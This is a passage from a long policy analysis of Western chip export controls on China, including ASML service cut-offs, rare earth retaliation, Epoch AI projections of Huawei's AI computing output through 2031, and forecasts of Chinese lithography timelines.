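Comparing types of machine also seems to support Dassen. In October 2022 American companies had to stop supplying China's advanced factories with etching and deposition tools, while ASML kept selling immersion lithography machines. From 2019 to 2024, Chinese companies' share of world sales grew considerably in etching and deposition but hardly changed in lithography. However, lithography machines are much harder to build, so Chinese companies would probably have made less progress there under any policy.

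The sales of Naura, China's largest toolmaker, suggest that the 2022 rule had less effect than either side assumes. Its annual reports show sales growth of 49% in 2020, 60% in 2021, 52% in 2022, 50% in 2023 and 35% in 2024. If the rule had been the main cause of Naura's success, growth should have sped up after 2022, but it slowed. The slowdown may also have other causes. The United States had already put Huawei and SMIC on the Entity List, which may have brought Naura customers earlier, and 50% growth is harder to sustain as a company gets bigger.

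*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study by economists at the Federal Reserve and elsewhere, examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. These suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones that the controls didn't cover. They didn't replace them with customers in the United States or friendly countries, and they lost about $130 billion in market value. The study covers American firms, so it doesn't show how good their Chinese replacements were. But it suggests that controls leave more of the market to Chinese suppliers than policymakers intend, and cost American companies revenue that they could have spent on research.

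The best evidence that the controls work comes from SMIC's factories. In December 2024, two years after the United States cut off supplies of American tools, a shortage of them was still holding back SMIC's 7 nm output, and Naura was still testing replacements a year later. The shortage eased only when SMIC got the missing machines through other Chinese factories. The controls therefore held down China's output of advanced chips for at least two years, but they also gave Naura a reason to improve.

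Denying China chipmaking equipment reduces its output at once but encourages domestic production over several years, so both sides of the dispute can point to real effects. The delay is longer for machines that are very hard to copy, which favours denying lithography machines over simpler equipment. The United States and its allies did nearly the opposite between 2022 and 2024.

Continued sales also seem unlikely to restore China's old dependence on ASML. SMIC began testing a Chinese immersion machine while it could still use its Dutch ones, and the 50% rule for new factories now pushes other chipmakers towards local suppliers. Nikon's failure to win customers is a poor guide to how Chinese toolmakers will do, because no government was forcing Nikon's potential customers to prepare for losing ASML. Chinese chipmakers now expect further restrictions, and allowing a few more sales won't change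 that. Threatening a ban and then delaying it gives them a reason to support local toolmakers and time to stock up on foreign machines.

### What would happen to machines without service

The case against cutting off service is stronger than the case against ending sales. Besides selling spare parts, ASML sends engineers to install, adjust and repair the machines and update their software. The Senate bill would forbid nearly all of this work at covered factories, including remote help and training.

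@lithos_graphein estimates that China has about 350 immersion machines, worth more than $25 billion. If ASML had to abandon them, Aishengna could service them, take them apart and copy the parts. The writer worries even more about the data the machines generate, which the factories using them can't see. ASML uses it to find faults and improve its next model. A Chinese toolmaker with the same data from hundreds of machines would get the feedback it has always lacked.

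One reply is that Chinese engineers don't need to wait for a ban before taking machines apart. The Shenzhen laboratory behind the EUV prototype is already dismantling components from DUV machines, and China owns enough machines to sacrifice a few. Engineers also can't learn how Zeiss polished a lens by examining it, just as Soviet engineers couldn't learn how to make an American chip from the finished product. Nikon needed years of help from Japanese chipmakers to improve its first stepper, and an immersion machine is far more complicated.

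This reply is more convincing about the hardware than about the data. Owning a machine doesn't give a factory access to ASML's diagnostic software, but Chinese engineers who had to keep 350 machines running without ASML would have a strong reason to break into it and would learn a lot from the repairs. Naura's replacement parts for Lam Research's machines are a smaller precedent.

Cutting off service would also reduce output, possibly by a lot. If China's 350 machines now run 90% of the time and would run only 70% of the time without ASML's help, the lost production would equal that of about 78 fully serviced machines, three times the number that Aishengna plans to make in 2026 and 2027 combined. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how far uptime would fall. Chinese engineers already do some maintenance, and factories could take parts from their worst machines to repair the best.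 If uptime fell only to 85%, the loss would equal the output of about 19 machines, roughly the number Aishengna hopes to make in 2027.

The choice therefore depends on how long the lead has to last. A government that cares most about China's chip output in the next two or three years would gain from ending service now, while one that wants to delay a Chinese rival to ASML into the 2030s has more reason to continue it. The threat of ending service also works only until a government carries it out, because Chinese factories would soon learn to manage without ASML. The House version, which requires licences without a policy of refusing them, would let officials keep that threat. For instance, they could permit basic repairs but refuse upgrades that improve alignment.

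### Rare earths and the limits of American pressure

China can also retaliate economically if the United States uses the chokepoint. It dominates the supply of rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets inside electric motors. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets made from them. Shipments fell, and some foreign car factories had to stop production within weeks.

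The United States responded in May by blocking sales of chip design software to China. It had lifted the ban by early July, after about six weeks, as part of a deal to restart rare earth shipments, even though American chip designers hadn't lost their lead and China hadn't replaced the software. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, also linked the return of H20 sales to China that month to the agreement on magnets.

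In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, covering more metals and some foreign-made products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. The controls on foreign-made products closely resembled American rules on foreign-made chips. At the end of that month the two governments agreed to a truce. For a year, China suspended the new controls and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended the Entity List to companies majority-owned by those on it. That rule would have made it harder for Chinese chipmakers to buy equipment through subsidiaries.

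Rare earths give China more power over American industry as a whole than over AI chips. Rhodium Group thinks that cutting off raw materials, magnets and batteries would hit makers of robots, drones and self-driving vehicles especially hard. But because a president has to weigh the whole economy, China can protect SMIC from export controls just as well by threatening to idle American car factories as by threatening Nvidia. In April 2026 Freifeld reported that the Trump administration had held back from updating its controls, which was one reason Congress tried to write them into law.

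The truce hasn't ruled out new restrictions. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said it went against "the common understandings between the two countries" and promised to do what was necessary in response. The MATCH Act would be a much larger test of the truce, because it would take away machines that China's chipmakers can't yet replace, at a time when American manufacturers still depend on Chinese magnets.

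## How much AI computing power China can make, 2026 to 2031

Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If it were limited to Chinese-made HBM, its output in 2028 would be about 1% of Nvidia's. These percentages depend on which kinds of memory Epoch AI counts, and they don't show whether a small share of a huge total might be enough.

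### The arithmetic for 2026

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips would have the computing power of 0.88 million Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia's that of 23 million. Huawei would therefore make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with about a seventh of the computing power. At the high end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia, Huawei would produce 6% as much computing power as Nvidia.

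The table divides Huawei's 1.5 million chips by memory source. The last column counts each Ascend 950 as half an H100 and assigns the rest of Epoch AI's total to the older 910C.

| Chip | Memory | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower Chinese memory, probably similar to LPDDR | 750,000 | 0.38 million |
| 910C | foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.34 million |
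| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.12 million |
| 950DT | foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.04 million |

Chips with foreign memory account for over 40% of this computing power. Without them, Huawei would make about 0.5 million H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's output. With Chinese HBM alone, it would make only 0.5% of Nvidia's output.

The 910C works out at about 0.8 of an H100, more than the newer 950, because the 910C's dies are much larger. Its performance in practice is probably lower. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, found that it performs 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

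The estimate for the 950DT now looks too high. As of 25 November 2026, no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, according to Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026). Five days later, CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) cited a broker's forecast that volume supply of the 950DT would come only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. But this makes little difference to the total. If every 950DT were delayed until 2027, Huawei's 2026 output would fall to 0.72 million H100-equivalents, or 3% of Nvidia's.

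Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own plans. Bloomberg had earlier reported a plan for up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Each 910C or 950 contains two logic dies, so that would be about 800,000 chips, just over half Epoch AI's figure.

### What Chinese HBM could support by 2028

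To project Huawei's output from Chinese HBM, Epoch AI starts with SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT will use for HBM. It then estimates Huawei's share, which falls as other Chinese designers compete for the same memory.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM wafers a month, at the end of the year | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| Huawei's share | 75% | 70% | 65% |

Epoch AI also assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. It allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip, so a chip finished in December contains memory that a factory started in July. CXMT also has less capacity for most of the year than at the end. Together, the delay and the lower capacity cut the 2026 estimate by three-quarters.

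On these assumptions, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM rises about eightfold in two years, to just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, while Nvidia's rises to nearly 100 million. Epoch AI breaks the gap into two factors that multiply together.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
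| Total computing power | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

China's growing memory supply closes most of the first gap, but Nvidia's better chips widen the second. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's main chip of 2028, the Rubin Ultra, to be nearly three times as fast as 2026's B300, with slightly less memory. Huawei's speed per gigabyte (GB) of memory, by contrast, falls from about 10 trillion operations a second in the 96 GB version of the 950DT to about 7 trillion in its successor, the 960DT. Huawei could put less memory on each chip, but it would then need more logic dies from SMIC.

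The Rubin Ultra's memory capacity is uncertain. Nvidia first planned 1,000 GB but has reportedly considered as little as 192 GB because HBM is scarce worldwide. More memory per chip would mean fewer chips from the same HBM supply. Even so, the overall gap remains more than 20-fold at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges.

Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, where its output from Chinese HBM would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Bandwidth is the better measure for a company that mainly wants to run chatbots, while total computing power matters more for training and for processing long prompts.

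CXMT's reported yield of 20% to 30% on its first HBM3E is a weak argument against the projection for 2028, because Epoch AI already expects yields to improve. If CXMT reached SK hynix's 70%, it would get nearly three times as much memory from the same wafers. The quality of the memory may be a bigger problem. The 960DT needs memory bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes (TB) a second. If it uses eight stacks, as the 910C does, each has to supply 1.2 TB a second, compared with 1 TB for each stack in the 950DT.

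Huawei hopes to get around this with its own memory design. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the memory will have 4,096 data connections, twice as many as the current HBM4 standard. Each connection could then run at half the speed without reducing total bandwidth. Huawei will present the design at a conference in February 2027, but a conference paper is not evidence that the memory can be made in quantity.

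### Other chip designers

Cambricon, one of Huawei's Chinese rivals, planned to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. About 300,000 of them would be its two best models. SMIC makes these on its N+2 process, and only about 20% of the largest dies work. Cambricon needs the same wafers and memory as Huawei, and much of its growth would use supplies that would otherwise go to Huawei.

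Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic AI computing power. That implies national output of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, nearly 5% of Nvidia's. Counting all Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), not just Huawei's, would raise the 2028 projection from 1 million to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

Comparing all of China with Nvidia alone makes China look about twice as strong as it is, because Nvidia also has rivals outside China, including Google and AMD, and uses only 52% of the world's HBM in 2026. If the other buyers got as much computing power from each gigabyte as Nvidia does, the world total would be about 44 million H100-equivalents and China's share would be about 2.5%.

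### Large-scale smuggling and an optimistic 2030

Epoch AI estimates that if smugglers brought Huawei ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese companies supplied, Huawei's output would rise to 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. It calls smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion even at $15 a gigabyte.

The price in late 2026 was far higher. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), an account of reporting by The Information, cites a broker in Shenzhen who said that one unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Even if that unit was a large 36 GB stack, the price was $111 a gigabyte. At that price, Epoch AI's scenario would cost about $300 billion, and the memory for one 960DT would cost $32,000, more than the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a whole 950DT.

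Huawei still seems to be counting on smuggled memory. It has told some customers that the 960DT will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK hynix, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. One smuggler has packaging companies attach HBM to processors too weak to need an export licence. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland, where workshops melt the solder and remove the memory. Many stacks crack or warp on the way. Stan doesn't say how much gets through, so the high price is the best evidence that it is far less than Chinese designers want.

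In an optimistic case for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month, well above an existing estimate of 1.4 million, and uses 30% of them for HBM. China's HBM capacity would then be 18 times its level at the end of 2026. Huawei would make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

This case assumes that Huawei's chip for 2029, the Ascend 980, can do 16 quadrillion operations a second in the 4-bit format FP4. HardverFokusz.hu's *2027-re csúszik a Huawei Ascend 960 AI-chipje* (2026) gives 28 quadrillion, which could raise the output to between 21 million and 32 million H100-equivalents. But the article wrongly describes the 960 as delayed, so its other figures may be unreliable too. A higher FP4 speed also may not mean a higher speed in FP8, the 8-bit format Epoch AI uses to calculate H100-equivalents.

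Logic dies could become the bottleneck before Huawei used that much memory. Fifteen million H100-equivalents a year would be about 30 million Ascend 950s. At 19 finished chips a wafer, which assumes a 35% die yield and some packaging losses, Huawei would need 130,000 wafers a month, more than China's reported goal of 100,000 for all its 7 nm and 5 nm production. If 60% of dies and 90% of packages worked, about 64,000 wafers a month would be enough. The optimistic case therefore requires both SMIC and CXMT to improve a great deal.

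### Huawei's roadmap

Huawei expects mainland China to lag in manufacturing "for a relatively long time", and has built its strategy around combining the chips it can get. In September 2026 it brought forward the 960DT by three quarters and the 960PR by one quarter, according to 杨 (2026), *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*. The table combines Huawei's announced plans with figures from Epoch AI and HardverFokusz.hu.

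| Chip | Planned for | Memory | Bandwidth | FP4 operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | late 2026 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 2 quadrillion |
| 960DT | early 2027 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 4 quadrillion |
| 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s | 8 quadrillion |
| 970 | 2028 | no figure | 14.4 TB/s | about 8 quadrillion |
| 980 | 2029 | 384 GB | no figure | 16 or 28 quadrillion |

Very little of this improvement can come from smaller transistors, because SMIC's next process, N+4, is only about 20% denser than N+3. Huawei therefore has to get most of the planned fourfold gain from the 950 to the 970 by making dies larger or putting more of them in each package, both of which reduce yields.

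Nvidia is enlarging its packages too. TSMC plans to increase package size from 5.5 times the largest possible die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in speed per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027. Huawei's 970 should come close to Nvidia's B200 in 2028, four years after the B200 arrived, so Huawei would be about as far behind then as it is now.

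Launching the 960PR earlier does not increase the supply of HBM, but the chip may not need any. It has the same ratio of bandwidth to memory capacity as the 950PR, which suggests that it uses the same kind of cheap memory. When Epoch AI made its projections, it saw no sign of another chip like this in Huawei's roadmap, and it left such chips out of its 1% figure for 2028. The 960PR is also twice as fast at FP4 as people expected, according to *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026).

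If Huawei made 750,000 of them in 2028, the number of 950PRs planned for 2026, they would add between 0.75 million and 1.5 million H100-equivalents, depending on their FP8 speed. Huawei's output from Chinese memory would then be about 2% of Nvidia's. That is probably a better central estimate than 1%, although much of the extra computing power would be useful mainly for processing prompts.

### Linking thousands of chips

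Large AI models run on many chips at once, and chips waiting for data from each other do no useful work. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by joining more of them with fast connections. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's system, and its Atlas 950 SuperPoD is designed to join up to 8,192. 杨 reports that Huawei says it has installed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C.

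Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best at connecting many chips together, but the numbers of chips are hard to compare. In Nvidia's 72-chip system, every chip can send 900 GB a second to any other, even when all of them are sending at once. Huawei's 384-chip system can do the same at 400 GB a second per chip, but its 8,192-chip system can't. The larger system connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in total. Each chip can send 1 TB a second into the network, but data for a distant chip has to share connections that may be congested. Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how much this slows the system.

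The design suits mixture-of-experts models, which are divided into many parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips gives the model more total memory bandwidth, and the messages between chips are tiny, so it matters less that each connection is slower than Nvidia's. A task that constantly moves large amounts of data between distant chips would run much worse.

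In Huawei's simulations of a 100,000-chip cluster, each chip does 2.75 times as much useful work when the cluster is built from systems of about 4,000 chips instead of ordinary eight-chip servers. Huawei also says that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in the ordinary cluster. If the share were exactly 40%, eliminating communication would make training only 1.67 times as fast. A gain of 2.75 times requires a share of at least 64%. The comparison is also with eight-chip servers, while Nvidia's customers already use systems of 72 chips.

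Huawei has claimed that the Atlas 950 will have 56.8 times as many chips as Nvidia's next system and 6.7 times the computing power, according to TrendForce. The comparison counts each Nvidia die as a chip, so it implies that one die is about 8.5 times as powerful as a Huawei chip. Each Nvidia package has two dies, so a package is about 17 times as powerful as a Huawei chip, close to Epoch AI's figure for 2027.

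These systems also need a lot of power and space. CloudMatrix uses nearly four times as much electricity as Nvidia's comparable system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* reported that Huawei's largest planned cluster would combine more than a million Ascend 960s. At 288 GB a chip, it would use all the Chinese HBM that Epoch AI expects Huawei to get in 2028. Better connections can raise the share of Huawei's computing power that does useful work, but they can't increase the number of chips.

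### Software

Software could narrow the gap faster than hardware. Epoch AI cites a test in which changing only the software that runs the model raised the output of each chip in an Nvidia system from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens a second. That nearly fivefold gain is larger than Huawei can expect from its next two generations of chips.

For now, software makes Huawei's position worse. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

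Nvidia's software improved because leading AI companies kept finding problems in it, and export controls now give Chinese developers a reason to do the same with Huawei's software. The 950 also supports a programming style closer to Nvidia's, which should make existing programs easier to move across. By October 2026, DeepSeek was working closely with Huawei on designing future chips, according to The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*. The failed R2 run is therefore becoming a less reliable guide to what Chinese developers can do.

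### LogicFolding

Huawei plans to stack logic dies on top of each other in the 2030s, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two layers fit nearly twice as many transistors into the same area. Signals can also take a short vertical path instead of a long horizontal one, which saves time and power. Huawei hopes to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031 with 5 nm-class transistors, though Epoch AI expects the result to use more power and cost more than a real 1.4 nm chip.

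Stacking could also help with memory. A chip's computing power grows with its area, but ordinary HBM connects at the edges. Doubling a die's length and width gives it four times the area but only twice the edge. Memory placed directly above or below the logic could connect across the whole surface.

Huawei is trying the method on phone chips first. Its 2026 Kirin chip folds only the most critical parts of the circuit, and Huawei reports 54% more transistors per unit of area, 41% less power and a 13% higher top speed. The power and speed gains come from different settings, so a phone can't have both at once.

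AI chips are much harder to fold than phone chips. Solder bumps are too large for the dense connections between two logic layers, so factories have to join tiny copper pads directly, a process called hybrid bonding. If they bond whole wafers, they can't discard bad dies first, and a pair works only if both dies do. At a defect rate where 70% of small phone dies work, about half of the phone-die pairs would work, compared with just over 1% of pairs of 800-square-millimetre dies. Removing heat from both layers is also harder, because an AI chip uses hundreds of watts while a phone chip uses about 10.

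China has some advantages in stacking chips. Its packaging industry is large, and the memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding. The United States and its allies also let China buy most of the bonding, alignment and polishing machines, but restrict some of the tools needed for stacks of three or more layers. Huawei may need a third layer to reach its 2031 target of 400 million transistors per square millimetre, since Epoch AI thinks two layers can hold at most about 310 million.

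The first Ascend chip with LogicFolding, the 990, isn't due until 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack logic in 2028, using a 1.6 nm-class process with about twice the density of SMIC's. LogicFolding could get Huawei past the limits of its lithography machines, but it is unlikely to reduce Nvidia's lead before the 2030s.

### Could a small share be enough?

A few per cent of Nvidia's output is still a lot of computing power. Huawei's 0.88 million H100-equivalents for 2026 are more than xAI had in total at the end of 2025. About 0.5 million of them come from chips with fast memory, which suit training better. Huawei calls clusters of 100,000 chips standard for training models with ten trillion parameters. By Epoch AI's estimates, it will make enough 910Cs and 950DTs in 2026 to fill seven such clusters.

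The Chinese government could therefore probably supply at least one developer with enough Huawei chips to train a very large model, if the software worked. Several companies have tested the 950DT and think it can train models of 10 trillion to 40 trillion parameters, according to the broker's report cited by CFi.CN. According to the headline of a September 2026 story listed by HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026), DeepSeek had already bought 160,000 Huawei chips, which is more than a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for the year.

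Staying at the frontier is harder because American companies keep buying more chips. A company that bought a tenth of Nvidia's output would get 2.3 million H100-equivalents in 2026, nearly three times Huawei's entire production. In 2028 it would get about 10 million, around five times what Huawei could make with Chinese memory of all kinds. China could concentrate its chips on one project, but would then have few left for other developers or for running the finished model.

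Meeting demand for running models may be the harder problem. Huawei says that Chinese users process about 500 trillion tokens a day and expects this to grow roughly 2,000-fold by 2030. Huawei has a reason to forecast high demand because it sells AI chips. But even in Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei's yearly output would be only 14 to 20 times as large in 2030 as in 2026. More efficient models, imports or computing power rented abroad would have to make up the difference.

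Military needs could be much smaller. Just 2% of Huawei's 2026 output would give the Chinese army about 18,000 H100-equivalents, and the government can give the army priority, as the Soviet government did with its scarce computers. That should be plenty for analysing intelligence or running models in weapons systems, so export controls probably can't deny China the chips for such uses. The controls could still matter if military advantage comes from having the best model or from running very large numbers of AI agents at once, since the army would then need about as much computing power as the largest AI companies.

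## Forecasts of when China will have its own lithography at scale

China's capacity to make AI chips in the 2030s depends heavily on when its factories get lithography machines that no foreign government can withhold. Forecasts since 2024 range from 2027 to 2044, partly because some forecasters count a single working prototype while others mean ordinary factory production.

### ASML's timetable applied to China

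The AI Futures Project and the publication The Substrate jointly published the most detailed forecast in June 2026. It estimates when two kinds of Chinese lithography machines will be in large-scale commercial use. Immersion DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips would let China make more AI chips without Dutch permission, and EUV machines that can make chips at 5 nm or better would let it make better AI chips.

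The forecasters measured how long these steps took the rest of the world, mainly ASML, and added that time to a Chinese starting date. They used two methods. The industry method starts from the year China began working on the technology. The product method starts from 2025 and adds the time ASML took to reach each step after it had a machine similar to China's best 2025 machine.

| Event and method | Start in China | Interval elsewhere | Sum |
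|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm DUV, industry | SMEE's founding, 2002 | Nikon's first DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018): 30 years | 2032 |
| 7 nm DUV, industry | SMEE's first machine with 248 nm light, 2011 | ASML's first such machine (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018): 27 years | 2038 |
| 7 nm DUV, product | Yuliangsheng's trial machine, 2025 | ASML's 2007 models to its NXT:1980Di (2015): 8 years | 2033 |
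| 7 nm DUV, product | Yuliangsheng's trial machine, 2025 | ASML's 2007 models to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018): 11 years | 2036 |
| 5 nm EUV, industry | Made in China 2025 plan, 2015 | EUV LLC (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm chips (2020): 23 years | 2038 |
| 5 nm EUV, industry | start of serious commercial work, 2021 | EUV LLC (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm chips (2020): 23 years | 2044 |
| 5 nm EUV, product | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | ASML's demonstration tools, at their 2008 level, to 2020: 12 years | 2037 |
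| 5 nm EUV, product | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | ASML's demonstration tools, at their 2006 level, to 2020: 14 years | 2039 |

Both methods give a midpoint of about 2035 for DUV, while for EUV one gives 2041 and the other 2038. The AI Futures Project offers these as base rates, simple estimates to adjust for the differences between China and ASML. It thinks forecasting either event in the 2020s requires a strong justification.

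The close agreement on DUV is less reassuring than it looks, because the forecasters could reasonably have chosen other dates. They based their 2033 figure on when ASML released a capable machine, but the event they were forecasting is a chipmaker selling 7 nm chips made with one, so 2036 fits better. If Yuliangsheng's machine is as good as ASML's 2009 model, as the Financial Times suggested, the date becomes 2034. Counting from each side's first immersion machine, ASML's in 2004 and China's in 2025, gives 2039.

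The 2032 figure is probably too early as a base rate. It treats the founding of SMEE, which had no product, as equivalent to Nikon's delivery of a working machine. SMEE also started almost from nothing, while ASML inherited research from Philips. But the long intervals include many years when no chipmaker needed a machine for 7 nm chips. After 1991, the industry went through many profitable generations of chips before it needed one. A toolmaker whose customers want 7 nm from the start shouldn't need 27 years.

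The EUV figures leave out the possibility that China's attempt fails, because they are based on the 23 years ASML took, and ASML's was the only attempt that succeeded. Nikon and Canon also worked on EUV for years, and both gave up.

### What the other forecasts date

In September 2026 the bank UBS predicted that China would produce immersion DUV machines in high volume within two to five years, but would not have its own EUV machine within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). UBS based this partly on a surge in Chinese patents, particularly for light sources and lasers. Its analyst François-Xavier Bouvignies, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*, thought China was roughly where ASML had been in 2004, 15 years before EUV reached mass production. If China also took 15 years,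 it would reach mass production in 2041, close to the AI Futures Project's dates.

Patents are weak evidence, though, because they show what researchers are working on but not whether a machine runs reliably. Researchers on a secret project also have good reason not to file them. China's EUV work is also weaker in mirrors, which have given the Shenzhen team more trouble than light sources have.

UBS's DUV forecast is compatible with the AI Futures Project's, though it looks much more optimistic. UBS forecast when China would make immersion machines in volume, without specifying that they must be able to make 7 nm chips. According to 信報財經新聞's *半導體丨瑞銀:中國光刻技術十年內難媲美艾司摩爾頂尖設備*, UBS also doubted that anyone outside China would use the machines, partly because their yield and output would probably lag behind ASML's.

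Others also expect China to need a decade or more for EUV. *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과"* (권, 2026) reports that Frank Rohmund, who runs Zeiss's semiconductor business, called 15 years a reasonable estimate. Rohmund knows better than almost anyone how hard the mirrors are to make, but he was responding to someone else's forecast just after the UBS note came out, and he admitted that Chinese progress was hard to measure. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in South Korea, told reporters that China could demonstrate a single EUV machine but was unlikely to have one fit for high-volume manufacturing within a decade, according to New Kerala.

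Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about China. In March 2026 he predicted that it would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. The AI Futures Project notes that ASML's EUV machines could be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. The Shenzhen prototype already qualifies on a loose reading of the term. Patel's DUV forecast requires all the parts to be made in China but doesn't specify a process node.

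ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, suggested in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. He was estimating the gap at the time, not predicting that China would catch up between 2034 and 2039.

Public forecasting sites are the most optimistic. In about June 2026, the 51 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV* together put the chance of this happening before 2033 at 87%. The forecast had been 90% in September 2025, before Reuters reported on the Shenzhen prototype, so that news seems to have made little difference. The forecast for Metaculus' *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (2023) rose from 85% to 90% over the same period, but a company can market a machine long before a factory can rely on it. Metaculus' *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?*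 (2023) had a central estimate of May 2027. The question requires a "fully functional" machine, but the AI Futures Project objects that a single prototype might count.

Two forecasting questions from late 2024 had more precise conditions. One of them, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024), required a machine that could expose at least 90 wafers an hour, and excluded prototypes. Forecasters gave this a 45% chance before 2030. At ASML's ratio of two watts of light-source power for each wafer an hour, such a machine would need a 180-watt source, while the best Chinese laboratory source had reached about 100 watts.

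In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024), forecasters gave a 37% chance that, before 2026, a Chinese immersion machine would expose 140 wafers an hour. By the deadline, the only known Chinese immersion machines were in trials. This one outcome isn't much evidence against the forecasters, since they had given the machine only a 37% chance. RAND later compared them with a panel of experts, who were slightly more accurate, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* (2026). But that comparison can only have tested the DUV forecasts, because the deadline for the EUV forecasts is still three years away.

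| Forecast | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | large-scale commercial use of Chinese DUV machines able to make 7 nm chips | 2032–2038 |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | large-scale commercial use of Chinese EUV machines at 5 nm or better | 2037–2044 |
| UBS, September 2026 | high-volume production of immersion DUV machines, at no particular node | 2028–2031 |
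| UBS, September 2026 | a real substitute for ASML's EUV machines | not before 2036 |
| Dylan Patel, March 2026 | fully domestic DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines | by 2030 |
| Christophe Fouquet, 2024 | no event, only the size of the gap | 10–15 years |
| Frank Rohmund, September 2026 | a Chinese EUV machine | about 2041 |
| Metaculus, about June 2026 | a "fully functional" Chinese EUV machine | May 2027 |
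| Metaculus, about June 2026 | volume production with EUV in a Chinese factory | 87% before 2033 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024 | a Chinese EUV machine that exposes 90 wafers an hour | 45% before 2030 |

Different definitions explain most of the disagreement about DUV, but not all of the disagreement about EUV. The 87% forecast and the AI Futures Project's are both about volume production. The 87% forecast doesn't require the machine to be Chinese, but China can't import one under current rules. To meet the deadline with its own machine, China would have to get from the Shenzhen prototype to volume production in about eight years. ASML and its customers took 11 to 13 years to get from their demonstration tools to the first commercial EUV chips, so China would have to be about one and a half times as fast. That is possible, but 87% seems far too high.

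### Reasons to expect China to be faster or slower than ASML

Chinese engineers already know which approach to EUV works. ASML tried making light from xenon before it settled on tin, so China can skip that step. Much of the knowledge is public. VerWey found that although ASML has a monopoly on the machines, the researchers and suppliers behind them are spread around the world.

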